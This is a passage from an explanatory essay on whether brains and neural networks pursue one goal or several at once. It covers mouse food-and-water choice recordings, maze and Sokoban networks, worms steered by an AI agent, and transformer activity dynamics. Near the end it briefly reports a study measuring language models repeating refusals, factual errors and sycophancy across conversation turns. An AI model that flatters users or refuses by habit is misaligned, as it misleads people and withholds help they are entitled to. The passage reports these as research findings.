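If a mouse has already settled on food or water, its brain activity should show this before the odour arrives. Richman and colleagues recorded from seven mice during the task, using four Neuropixels probes in each to capture many hundreds of neurons at once. The probes passed through frontal and motor cortex, the basal ganglia, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and parts of the midbrain. A mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons, so these recordings sample a very small part of it, unlike the whole-brain imaging of worms.

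The researchers used neural activity from the second before each odour. The mouse did not yet know when the odour would come or whether it would be Go or No-Go, so it had little reason to start a lick. They averaged each neuron's firing rate before water choices and before food choices, and took the difference. The goal dimension is the direction these differences form in a space with one dimension for each of the roughly 1,000 neurons.

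An invented example with two neurons shows how it works. Suppose that neuron A averages 4 spikes a second before food choices and 8 before water choices, while neuron B averages 6 and 3. The goal dimension is then the direction (4, −3), which has length 5. The midpoint between the two averages is (6, 4.5). If the neurons fire at 7 and 4 spikes a second just before an odour, they are at (1, −0.5) relative to the midpoint. Their position along the goal dimension is

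(4 × 1 + (−3) × (−0.5)) ÷ 5 = 1.1.

On the same scale, the average is 2.5 before water choices and −2.5 before food choices. The best guess is that this mouse will choose water. In most of their analyses, Richman and colleagues used a linear classifier to set the weights, which also accounts for how noisy each neuron is.

Slow drift could confound any such readout. If a mouse mostly ate early in a session and mostly drank late, anything that changed over the hour would seem to predict its choices. The researchers therefore tested the classifier on choices shortly before and after a switch, which were close together in time and had been excluded from training. It still predicted the coming choice with high accuracy.

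About 20% of the recorded neurons carried significant information about the coming choice. They were spread over many regions, with more of the information in the hypothalamus and midbrain than in the cortex. Activity along the decoded direction explained about 10% of the population's trial-to-trial variance, which is a lot for one direction among a thousand. The researchers found this direction because they knew which goal the mouse went on to pursue. Its variance alone would not have identified it as the one that mattered for the choice.

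The classifier did equally well after No-Go trials, in which the mouse had received nothing, which suggests the signal was not an aftertaste of the last reward. Richman and colleagues found that video of the mouse's face also predicted the coming choice, though less well than the neurons did, and that no single obvious movement revealed the choice. Some of the neural signal may therefore reflect posture or small movements. Much of the neural activity in worms also reflects movement.

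Within a run, activity stayed on one side of the goal dimension, even during the No-Go trials in between. When the mouse changed its choice, the activity moved quickly to the other side. This suggests that a hungry and thirsty mouse has already settled on food or water before either is offered.

### A landscape that both needs shape

Richman and colleagues then asked what keeps the activity on one side and what makes it cross. They modeled it with the equation physicists use for a particle jostled by water molecules. The activity in this model behaves much like the ball on a track with two dips, except that the track changes shape as the mouse eats and drinks.

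The state of the need-related activity is now a ball on a surface with three wells: one for food, one for water and one for everything else a mouse might want. Let T stand for thirst and H for hunger. With positive bell curves W, F and O centred on the water, food and other wells, the height of the surface at position x is

U(x) = −log(s × T × W(x) + s × H × F(x) + O(x)).

The minus sign turns the bells into hollows, and the number s sets how heavily hunger and thirst weigh against other needs. In each short time step dt, the ball moves by

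−g × (slope of U at x) × dt + n × √dt × (a random draw).

The first term rolls the ball downhill, with a strength g. The second shakes it, with a strength n.

A simulated session starts with high hunger and thirst, so the food and water wells are both deep. The ball settles in one of them and jitters there. When a Go odour comes, the choice depends on which region the ball is in. Each drop of food or water slightly lowers the matching need some minutes later, which makes the matching well shallower. Occasionally, the shaking carries the ball over the ridge into the other well, and the simulated mouse switches. Once both wells are shallow, the ball spends most of its time in the third well, and the mouse stops responding.

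Needs have only an indirect effect in this model. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of thirst deepens the water well by about 0.7 on the scale of U. The pull of a well is also local. With the well spacing and width that Richman and colleagues chose, and with equal needs, the water bell is only 0.4% as high as the food bell at the centre of the food well. A thirsty mouse therefore keeps eating while the ball is deep in the food well, and thirst gains influence only when the ball wanders towards the ridge, so the model can produce long runs even when needs are strong.

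The researchers adjusted g, n and s to fit the mice's choices. The simulations then reproduced the run lengths and the effect of relative need, which is reassuring but not surprising, since those numbers came from the same choices. The model also implies that waiting alone should make a switch more likely, because the ball keeps moving between trials. If crossings happen at the same rate ω in both directions, the chance that a mouse will have changed sides after t seconds is

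½ × (1 − e^(−2ωt)).

With an illustrative rate of 0.01 per second, the predicted chance of a switch is 6.5% after 7 seconds and 16.5% after 20 seconds. The mice switched more often after longer waits, but the predicted curve fit the data only loosely (R² = 0.41).

The neural recordings were a stricter test because the researchers had not used them to set the parameters. If switches happen when the ball drifts over the ridge, then activity just before a switch should often be near the midpoint, where it predicts the next choice poorly. Activity did predict the next choice less well around switches, and its closeness to the midpoint forecast an upcoming switch better than chance. Activity after the mouse received its reward still showed clearly which reward it was, so the recordings had not become worse at those moments.

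### Random crossings or a push from outside

A separate controller could produce similar switches by pushing the activity from one well to the other. Such a controller could change how many agents we count, because the agency might lie in the mechanism that selects between goals, as it might in the router that Marks and colleagues describe.

Richman and colleagues simulated such a controller. They kept the wells, reduced the noise until the ball never crossed by itself, and added an outside force that pushed it across at random times. In this model, the ball comes near the ridge only when it is about to cross, whereas in the noise-driven model it often approaches the ridge and falls back. Activity in the mice often entered the boundary zone and returned without a switch, as the noise-driven model predicts.

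This counts against one kind of controller, which always pushes equally hard. Richman and colleagues acknowledge that pushes of varying strength would be harder to tell from noise. The noise in the physicists' equation stands for all the collisions that nobody tracks, and here it stands for all the fast activity that the model leaves out. That would include a process in an unrecorded region that pulled irregularly towards water.

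A more direct test was to change one need and observe the neural activity. Richman and colleagues first checked how such a change affected behaviour. They used ten-second bursts of light to activate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ while two mice that were hungry but not short of water performed the task. Some of the 69 bursts made a mouse switch from food to water, and others had no visible effect. When a mouse switched, it often kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

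The researchers then repeated the stimulation while recording neurons during a quiet waiting period, with the spouts out of reach and no odours, to limit the influence of behaviour. The mice performed the task afterwards, and the researchers used activity from the task to define the goal dimension for that session. The stimulation moved activity along this dimension towards the water side, and the effect faded slowly after the light was turned off. Activity along a comparison direction, which separated Go from No-Go odours, did not change significantly. So stimulating thirst neurons can shift the same pattern of activity that later distinguishes drinking from eating, even when the mouse has nothing to drink.

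Individual bursts again had mixed effects, which the landscape may explain. In the simulated behavioural test, the researchers raised thirst to about 36 times the level of hunger. At the centre of the food well, thirst still has only about an eighth of the weight of hunger, so the outcome depends on where the ball is when the light comes on.

The model also predicts that responses fall into two clusters, one for bursts that moved the activity across and one for bursts that left it where it was. In the simulation, two clusters fit far better than one, scoring 13.2 against 48.0 on a measure where lower is better. In the mice, the difference was much smaller, at 45.0 against 48.4. The recordings, which cover 61 bursts in three sessions with two mice, support an effect of thirst on the goal dimension but are weak evidence that the effect is all-or-nothing. For the stimulation runs, Richman and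 colleagues also multiplied the slope term by 3.3, a value chosen to match the behavioural results. They report that the original value gave similar patterns but matched less closely.

### Whether both goals were active at once

The simplest reading of these results is that many drives shape one goal state. Hunger and thirst are always present and both alter the landscape, but the activity is in one place on it at a time, and that place determines what the mouse does. Under the three hypotheses, this is switching between goals, with competition among the needs that influence them. The activity's position is a single variable, but the goal doesn't persist, because it changes whenever the activity crosses the ridge.

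Work on hunger neurons supports the idea that a brain can register a need in one set of cells and the motivation to act on it in another. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (2024) compared two types of cell in mice that were seeking food. Activity in one type fell when the mouse could expect to gain food and rebounded when the food became inaccessible, as expected of a need. Activity in the other rose once food was accessible and dropped sharply after the mouse had eaten, as expected of motivation.

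Richman and colleagues found that the timing and intensity of licking did not detectably depend on how close a mouse's activity had been to the midpoint of the goal dimension. If the losing goal still influenced behaviour, a mouse with activity near the midpoint might have licked later or more weakly than one with activity far to one side. The brain's response after the odour did vary with the earlier position on the goal dimension, so any leftover conflict seems to have disappeared between that response and the licking.

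However, the task forced a single choice, because the first lick settled each trial and a mouse cannot lick in two directions at once. Its output would therefore look unified in any case, as with the crawling worms.

The goal dimension has a similar limitation because it measures the difference between two patterns. If one group of neurons fires when the mouse pursues food and an equally large group fires when it pursues water, the difference is zero both when the two groups fire strongly and when they are silent. Activity near the midpoint before a switch could therefore mean that the mouse had briefly lost interest in both goals or that it was pursuing both at full strength. The landscape model does not help distinguish these cases, because it represents the activity as a single ball by assumption.

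Dekleva and colleagues avoided this problem in monkeys by using trials with one target to locate each plan separately. Researchers could do the same in mice by finding the food pattern in animals that are only hungry and the water pattern in animals that are only thirsty, then measuring each pattern independently in animals that are hungry and thirsty. They could also run a version of this test on language models, where they can record every unit.

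Another limit is that the probes sampled only part of the brain. Richman and colleagues found no single region that controlled the switches, but they note that they may have missed one. Because the signal is so widespread, it's hard to tell whether many regions maintain the state together or one small region maintains it and sends it to the rest. Allen's stimulation experiment showed that a signal from a few thirst neurons can spread widely.

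Food and water are also an unusually simple case of competing needs, since neither is urgent from one second to the next. In The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?*, the neuroscientist Nicholas Betley points out that the model leaves out immediate threats and pain. His group found that hungry mice spent less time licking an inflamed paw but reacted as usual to brief pain from heat or pressure. A landscape could account for this difference by giving sudden pain a very deep well, but so could a separate process that interrupts whatever the animal is doing.

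Needs can also act on one another before they reach any shared goal state. The Transmitter describes work by Henning Fenselau's group on a part of the brain that combines hunger and anxiety signals. Active hunger neurons there strengthened their own input and weakened the input that carried anxiety. In Richman's landscape, thirst does not affect hunger, and each need only deepens its own well. Fenselau's result is closer to simultaneous competition, in which one drive suppresses another while both are active. A probe that read only the final choice between eating and fleeing would miss this suppression.

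## Networks and animals with known goals: do the methods give the right answer?

The mouse researchers could not check their result, because nobody knows how a mouse's brain arranges hunger and thirst. Small artificial networks are easier to check because their makers know what they rewarded, can record every unit, and can repeat a trial with a single number changed. If a method miscounts goals in these networks, its count for a mouse or a language model deserves little trust.

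### A network drawn to cheese and to a corner

One early attempt to find goals inside a trained network used a simulated mouse in a maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that another group had trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 block of squares in the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues then put it anywhere in the maze.

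In some mazes the mouse went to the cheese, in others it ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, and occasionally it reached neither. The researchers focused on 5,239 mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even when the number of steps was the same. Since the mouse can't walk through walls, a planner trying to reach the cheese quickly would count only steps. The mouse's choice therefore seems to depend partly on how near the cheese looks.

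So a single reward produced two tendencies, and inferring the network's goals from its reward would have given the wrong answer. The network's behavior also depended on how much the cheese's position varied in training. Related networks that had found cheese only in the corner square, or only in the 2 by 2 block around it, did not go after cheese elsewhere at all.

### Weakening one pull

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues picked out 11 channels by eye in which activity peaked at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers across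 all the channels often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze. Moving the real cheese there did so more often, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

The researchers also steered the whole layer. They ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activity the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every later step made the mouse much less likely to turn off towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the pull of the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that pull. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector together produced both effects.

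In an appendix, Mini and colleagues report a simpler explanation than two separately adjustable goals. Subtracting the cheese vector probably hid the cheese from the rest of the network and left any desire for cheese unchanged. The subtraction often led to the same behaviour as removing the cheese from the picture, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Adding a vector that controlled the desire for cheese should have strengthened that desire, but adding the cheese vector did nothing. That would make sense if the vector affected only whether the network could see the cheese, which was already visible. In a few mazes, subtracting the vector and removing the cheese had different effects, so this explanation is incomplete.

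Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has "multiple context-dependent goals". That is a fair description of its behaviour, but two different mechanisms could produce it. The network might have a single policy that applies the same rule in every maze: give the corner a fixed score, give the cheese a score that falls with distance, and head for whichever scores higher. Or it might contain two circuits that push the mouse in different directions, with the mouse following the stronger one. In both cases the choice depends on distance, and hiding the cheese sends the mouse to the corner. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether a corner circuit stays active while the mouse is heading for the cheese, and whether weakening that circuit makes the mouse go further for cheese. Subtracting the corner vector was the obvious way to weaken it, but this had no effect.

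### Consistent choices and competing plans

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a hundred maze networks in a more controlled way. Each learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, and most then learned to reach a second object instead. Brown and Young offered every network 276 pairs of objects, in 100 mazes per pair, and asked whether a single score for each object could explain the choices. If objects A and B have scores a and b, the network should choose A with probability

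1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If A scores 1 point above B, A wins 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 point above C, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Nothing in training required this consistency, but scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favourite in 89.7% of the rest.

A network with one stable ranking behaves much like a single agent. However, the networks still favored features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked them. If one circuit raises the score of crosses and another raises the score of red things, the total scores form a perfectly consistent ranking, though two processes produced it. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence for a single goal inside the network.

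Work on the puzzle game Sokoban has examined the mechanism more closely. The player pushes boxes onto targets, and since boxes can't be pulled, a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from each step to the next. They trained probes to read, for every square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. Together, these readings formed routes from boxes to targets, and the network appeared to extend several routes at once. An experiment showed that these decoded plans guide behaviour. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activity along the probes' directions to favour the long one. With edits to the last layer, the network pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts,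 compared with 4.1% for edits along random directions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed the inside of a network of the same design and found channels that each store planned moves in one direction. In a level with two equally good routes for one box, both routes were active at first. Channels for different directions inhibit each other at each square, so the slightly stronger route suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

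Here two plans compete at the same time, and the connections that make them compete are visible. A recording that missed those first steps would have shown a single plan. But the competing plans were two routes to the same target. Two plans can also be active without competing. The network has a separate set of channels for moves it will make much later, which lack this inhibition, so it can hold plans to push two boxes through the same square at different times.

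The network also generally prefers the shorter of two routes, but no channel stores this preference, and the activity in its plan channels doesn't reflect a route's length. Routes grow by a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first. A search for an internal state that represents "prefer short routes" would therefore fail.

Taufeeque and colleagues also found that earlier probes had put weight on channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Edits along a probe for the player's own movements produced the intended move 20.7% of the time, while direct edits to the channels that carry the plan did so 53.2% of the time. The same caution applies to probes of larger systems. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a rough map of a grid, including the goal's location, from a language model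 agent.

### Why clusters and stable states don't count tasks

In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 related tasks and found clusters of activity. Counting would be easy if every task had its own cluster. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks to work out what such clusters do.

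In one of these tasks, the network receives a direction, remembers it through a delay and responds in that direction. In a partner task, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input tells it which task to do. Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are states where the activity stays constant as long as the input does. They then gradually changed the task input from one task to the other and tracked how the fixed points moved. While the direction was being shown, each task drew the activity towards a different fixed point. During the delay and the response, both tasks used the same ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each response direction. Someone counting structures during the delay would therefore find one, even though the two tasks require opposite responses.

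Much larger networks without noise also shared parts, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing. In networks whose units could have only positive activity, particular clusters of units carried out the shared parts, and disabling a cluster worsened performance on the tasks that relied on its part. A cluster therefore corresponds to a piece of computation, such as holding a direction in memory. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, found similar sharing in monkeys that switched between three related tasks.

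It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and count one goal as several. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of choice between offers. Activity for four of the tasks lay in largely overlapping parts of the state space, while activity for the fifth was nearly at right angles to the rest. The fifth task presented the offers one after another, so the networks had to remember them. Its separate region of state space reflected this need for memory rather than a separate goal.

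Counting stable states is also an unreliable way to count the separate processes in a network. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) tests methods from neuroscience on simulated recordings from networks whose workings can be inspected. One of these networks stores three yes-or-no memories, and its activity typically settles at one of the eight corners of a cube. Three independent two-position switches have eight combinations, so the eight stable states might belong to three separate processes or to one process with eight options. Pushing the activity along one edge of the cube would help to decide, because if the switches were independent, the other two memories would stay the same.

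Pushing a network's activity can also reveal connections that recording alone cannot. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) compares two tiny networks whose activity follows exactly the same path although their wiring differs. To illustrate how this can happen, suppose x is activity that drives behaviour and y is the activity of a dormant rival goal. In network A, x shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and y to 0.5. Network B also adds 0.3 × y to x. If y starts at zero, it stays there, and the two networks produce identical recordings. If y is then pushed up to 1, x doesn't change course in network A, but in network B it rises above its normal course by 0.30 after one step, 0.42 after two and 0.45 after three, before the effect fades. The push shows that only network B has a rival goal that could affect behaviour.

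### A worm with a second controller

Researchers still have to infer the number of goals in all these networks. In *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents* (2024), Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan knew that two controllers were at work because they had added one of them. They bred *C. elegans* worms with neurons that respond to light and followed each worm with a camera. An artificial agent received the worm's position and posture over the previous five seconds and decided, from moment to moment, whether to turn on a lamp. The agent had trained on five hours of recordings in which the lamp flashed at random, and had learned which flashes brought a worm closer to a chosen target.

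In five of six strains, worms whose light the agent controlled got closer to the target than worms with no light or random light. The agent adapted to the light's effect, which was mostly to send the worm forwards in one strain and mostly to make it reverse in another. The agent was a committee of 20 or 30 networks that had trained separately and voted on every flash. Even here, counting the worm and the agent as two depends on treating the committee as one controller.

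The researchers then set the agent's target half a centimetre from a patch of food. Worms of one strain reached the food in eight of ten trials, although the agent was still working to hold them at its target. Without the agent, none of ten worms found the food. According to Harvard MCB's *AI Agents Help Worms Find Food by Integrating with Their Nervous Systems*, the worms first reached the agent's target and then left it for the food, which suggests that they could override the agent. In other trials, the researchers scattered paper obstacles that the agent had no information about. Worms of the same strain got round them to food in 11 of 20 trials with the agent and in none of 20 without it.

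The evidence for overriding is weaker than it sounds. Every worm started at the far side of the dish, so the trials without the agent show only that worms seldom cross the dish unaided. A worm already half a centimetre from food, under a fairly imprecise controller, might reach it by accident, and those trials don't measure how often that would happen. A better comparison would use the same target with no food nearby and measure how often worms strayed to where the food had been.

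If the worms did override the agent, both controllers were active at once, even though the behaviour looked like switching from one target to the other. An observer who had only the worm's track could easily pick the wrong hypothesis. Li and colleagues did not record the worms' neurons, so their experiment doesn't show whether analysing brain activity would have worked better. Such an analysis would also be difficult because the agent's computation takes place outside the worm, and the recording would contain only its effects.

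Versteeg and colleagues call the resulting error dynamical misattribution. A model can attribute the same activity to a system's internal dynamics or to unmeasured inputs, and observation alone cannot show which is right. The same doubt applies to the noise in the mouse landscape. Versteeg and colleagues also warn that a model may reproduce recorded activity almost perfectly and still get the dynamics wrong. Models with features the real system lacks often reproduce the activity better than models without them.

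### What the microprocessor test implies

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a system that engineers understand completely, a simulation of an old computer chip running video games. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some that only one game needed. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that has nothing to do with any particular game, so calling them the transistors for that game would be misleading. The methods revealed real patterns in the data but not how the chip processes information.

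Lesions can mislead because a part, such as a transistor, can be necessary for one behaviour without representing that behaviour. Damage to a shared memory ring would likewise spoil several tasks at once. An analyst can also easily study the chip at the wrong level. The same transistors run every game, and what happens in a game depends on the program in memory. Counting agents from the hardware would miss differences between programs, much as counting them from a language model's weights misses a change of persona.

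Despite this failure, these methods may still be able to count goals. Working out the whole design of a chip is far harder than finding out whether two plans are active at once. Taufeeque and colleagues managed the easier task in Sokoban because they knew what a plan would look like and could cut the connections between two rival plans. Single units may also reveal more in a neural network than in a chip, because training shapes a network's units around its tasks, while engineers design transistors to be general-purpose.

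A fairer test of whether the methods can count goals would hide the number of goals from the analysts and ask them to find it. The builders could not infer that number from the reward, since the maze network developed two pulls from one reward. They would have to join separate controllers, as Li and colleagues did, and confirm that each can direct behaviour when the other is disconnected.

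## Following a transformer's activity over layers, tokens and turns

Most of the methods described so far follow activity as it changes over time, but a transformer has no obvious unit of time. It computes nothing between one token and the next, so its state is the same whether a user replies at once or after an hour. Anyone who wants to plot its activity as a path has to decide what counts as a step.

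### Choosing a time axis

| One step | What carries information forward | Could it hold a lasting goal? |
|---|---|---|
| One layer to the next, for a single token | The residual stream | No, because the path ends once the network has computed the next token |
| One token to the next, at a fixed layer | The KV cache and the text so far | Yes, for as long as the conversation lasts |
| One turn of a conversation to the next | The transcript | Yes, if reading the transcript leads the network to rebuild the goal |

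*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the path through the layers "vertical" and the path from token to token "horizontal". Each layer has its own weights, so the rule that updates the activity changes at every step of a vertical path. In Llama 3.1 8B, this path is only 32 layers long, and the next token starts a new one from its own embedding vector.

Horizontal paths last longer, but attention passes information from earlier tokens only to higher layers. The activity leaving layer 15 at one token therefore has no direct effect on the activity leaving layer 15 at the next. If a researcher pushes the activity leaving layer 15 at a single token and the next word stays the same, that layer's activity at the next token will be exactly what it would have been without the push. The network's design guarantees this for any push that leaves the next word unchanged, so it isn't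 evidence of a very deep basin of attraction, though it looks like one.

Even less needs to persist between turns, because chat services resend the earlier conversation with each new message, as *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A goal could also last without being carried forward if training had built it into the weights, since the network could then produce the same goal state afresh at every token of every conversation.

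### What is easier and harder than in an animal

Researchers can record and change every unit of a transformer, as they can in the small networks. This rules out a competing process in an unrecorded region, which was possible in the mice.

A mouse can seek food in one trial and water in the next, even in the same surroundings, but a transformer that reads the same text twice has the same activity both times, apart from tiny rounding differences. Two runs on the same text can diverge only after random sampling has given them different tokens. In the earlier example of translating or capitalising "house", the network could switch tasks between runs only if something in the text varied, such as the order of the word list.

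However, small differences can grow. When Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the vectors for a prompt, the paths separated in sudden jumps while staying within a bounded region. Once one word differs, the two runs also have different inputs. A push that seems to change a model's goal may therefore have worked by changing one early word.

The biggest difficulty is that the text drives much of the activity. The loop of neural activity in immobilised worms continued in constant surroundings, but a transformer receives a new token at each step along the text. A conversation about cooking will produce different activity from one about war, even if the model's goals are the same in both.

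### Paths through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, studied Llama 3.1 8B much as neuroscientists study a brain area. They recorded all 4,096 units of the residual stream at 64 points, two in each layer, for the last token of each of 1,000 short passages. They plotted each unit's activity against its rate of change. The average unit's path in these plots made 10.74 rotations over the course of the network, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers.

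This control is too weak. A value can rise only while its rate of change is positive, so almost any fluctuating signal tends to circle in such a plot. A randomly drifting signal would make about 11 rotations in 64 steps if its rate of change at each step were calculated from the steps on either side. So the rotations are probably not a sign of organisation.

Fernando and Guitchounts also reduced the activity to two principal components, moved it to various points in that plane, and let the remaining layers run. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the activity headed back towards its usual path. After moves at the first or last layer, it often ended up far from it. The return resembles a basin of attraction, but unrelated passages follow much the same route through this plane, so the route probably reflects how the network processes any text. Each move was also drastic, because it discarded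 everything outside the two components.

In a follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated exactly how a very small change at the first layer affects the last. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects are confined to about 7 directions out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, the number fell from about 326 before training to 42 after it, so training caused much of the narrowing. If steering along a direction has no effect on behaviour, the change may have faded before it reached the output, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a goal lies in that direction.

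Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, looked for a simple description of the whole path. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token passages and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Keeping only the 256 strongest directions after each layer changed the model's predictions by about a tenth as much as swapping in an unrelated passage. A rotation and a stretch at each layer, plus random noise whose variance grew by about 20% per layer, reproduced the spread of the paths well. The noise stands for everything that the token's current position leaves out, including the rest of the passage, and not for any randomness in the network itself.

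The paper's controls were stronger than shuffling the layers. Strings of random tokens followed a path close to that of real text, though a simple classifier could tell the two apart at every layer. In an untrained copy of GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the model of the noise no longer fitted. Training therefore creates the curved path, which keeps much of its shape even when the text is meaningless. The 256 dimensions describe how this network processes language and have no bearing on how many goals it has.

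Activity rolls downhill in the mouse landscape, but a map of where a transformer's activity gathers is a poor guide to where the layers will send it. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested whether activity rolls towards the regions where it is most often found, using the average path leading up to each of thousands of different tokens in two small models. If it did, every step would point at least partly towards higher density. In the smaller model only 48% of steps did, against 49% when Quemy paired each step with the density around a different token. The steps partly followed some other landscape, but between 4% and 45% of the predictable movement was rotation, which no landscape can produce.

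### Paths along a text

A lasting goal would have to be detectable from token to token, even as the statistics of the network's activity change. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured the dimension of activity at successive positions in a text. The dimension rose steadily in ordinary texts but stayed nearly flat in artificial data whose statistics did not change with position. Up to about 80% of the variance at a token lay in directions already present in the activity for the preceding tokens. Because the statistics change with position, comparing the start and end of a conversation will find differences whether or not any goal has changed. The mouse researchers guarded against a similar drift by testing their classifier on choices close together in time.

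Lubana and colleagues built a tool that separates a transformer's activity into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed between events. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. A lasting goal should also be in the predictable part, but so are the topic, the scene and the speaker. A researcher who finds a slowly changing signal there has to rule these out.

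The cleanest experiment on changes over the course of a text tracks a model's beliefs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of random numbers with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After 1,000 numbers, the mean jumped to 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. A plain average of the whole list would have reached only 392 after another 300 numbers, so the model was giving the old numbers much less weight. Its predictions also became more spread out, and took about 300 tokens to narrow again.

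The path of the predictions settled in two places, one for each source of numbers. The experimenters put both states into the input, so although the path looks like switching between two internal states, nothing suggests that the network would have moved between them by itself, as the mice did between food and water. Sarfati and colleagues interpret the spread-out phase as uncertainty about the source. If the model briefly held both beliefs at once during this phase, its predictions should form two humps, near 300 and 700, whereas a single uncertain belief would give one wide hump.

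They also tried to steer the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 by pushing its activity halfway along the straight line towards the state for 700. This made the predictions far too spread out. The states for intermediate means lie on a curve, and steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to normal. A goal dimension is also a straight line, so pushing a network along one could take it through states that it never enters by itself. Its behaviour there would be weak evidence about how it normally changes goals.

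Some statistical models of these paths assume switching. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes a reasoning trace, the working that a language model writes out before its answer, as a noisy path whose rules depend on a hidden regime. Fitting a statistical model that assumes several regimes will produce several, so the fit supports switching only if the model predicts new traces better than one with a single regime. Low-dimensional activity is no more decisive here than it was in worms. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) found it in every language model tested and across different kinds of prompt, so it can't be used to distinguish one goal from another.

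### Runs of behaviour across turns

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour in one turn carries over to the next. They put series of related questions to three open models and recorded whether each answer contained a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each behaviour, they added the probability of repeating it to the probability of repeating its absence. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31 overall and nearly 1.6 for refusals. On the same scale, the mice choosing between food and water score 1.84.

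Behaviours with higher sums also had more widely separated patterns of activity, and Simhi and colleagues describe the model as geometrically trapped. But they had grouped the questions by similarity. A model that judged each question separately would also refuse several in a row if the most harmful questions were next to each other. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, which fits both explanations. Asking the same questions in separate conversations would show how much the conversation history adds.

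Conversations between copies of a model avoid part of this problem, because no user brings in new topics. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which the persona of Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### Eight personas in one reasoning trace

*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording several goal-like states in one trace. The researchers started from a theory of how people solve mathematical problems and defined eight personas: interpreter, analyst, planner, solver, explorer, verifier, monitor and arbiter. Each has a persona vector, a direction in activation space that tracks it. To find the planner vector, they had a model answer questions when instructed to respond like a strategic planner, and again when instructed not to plan.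 They then subtracted the model's average activity in the second case from its average activity in the first.

They measured how far a model's activity extended along each vector at every token, and called the resulting eight curves a polylogue. They stress that the word does not imply separate agents. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. On average, the interpreter was strongest at the start of a trace and the arbiter, which commits to an answer, at the end. The explorer and the solver were active in between.

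Herrmann and colleagues also report effective ranks of 3.74 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 2.68 for Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. They calculated these ranks from the eight persona vectors alone, which stay the same throughout every trace. The ranks therefore contain no information about what happens during reasoning, and they are not a count of processes.

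The effective rank is the participation ratio applied to a set of vectors. For two vectors of equal length, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, it is

2 ÷ (1 + c²).

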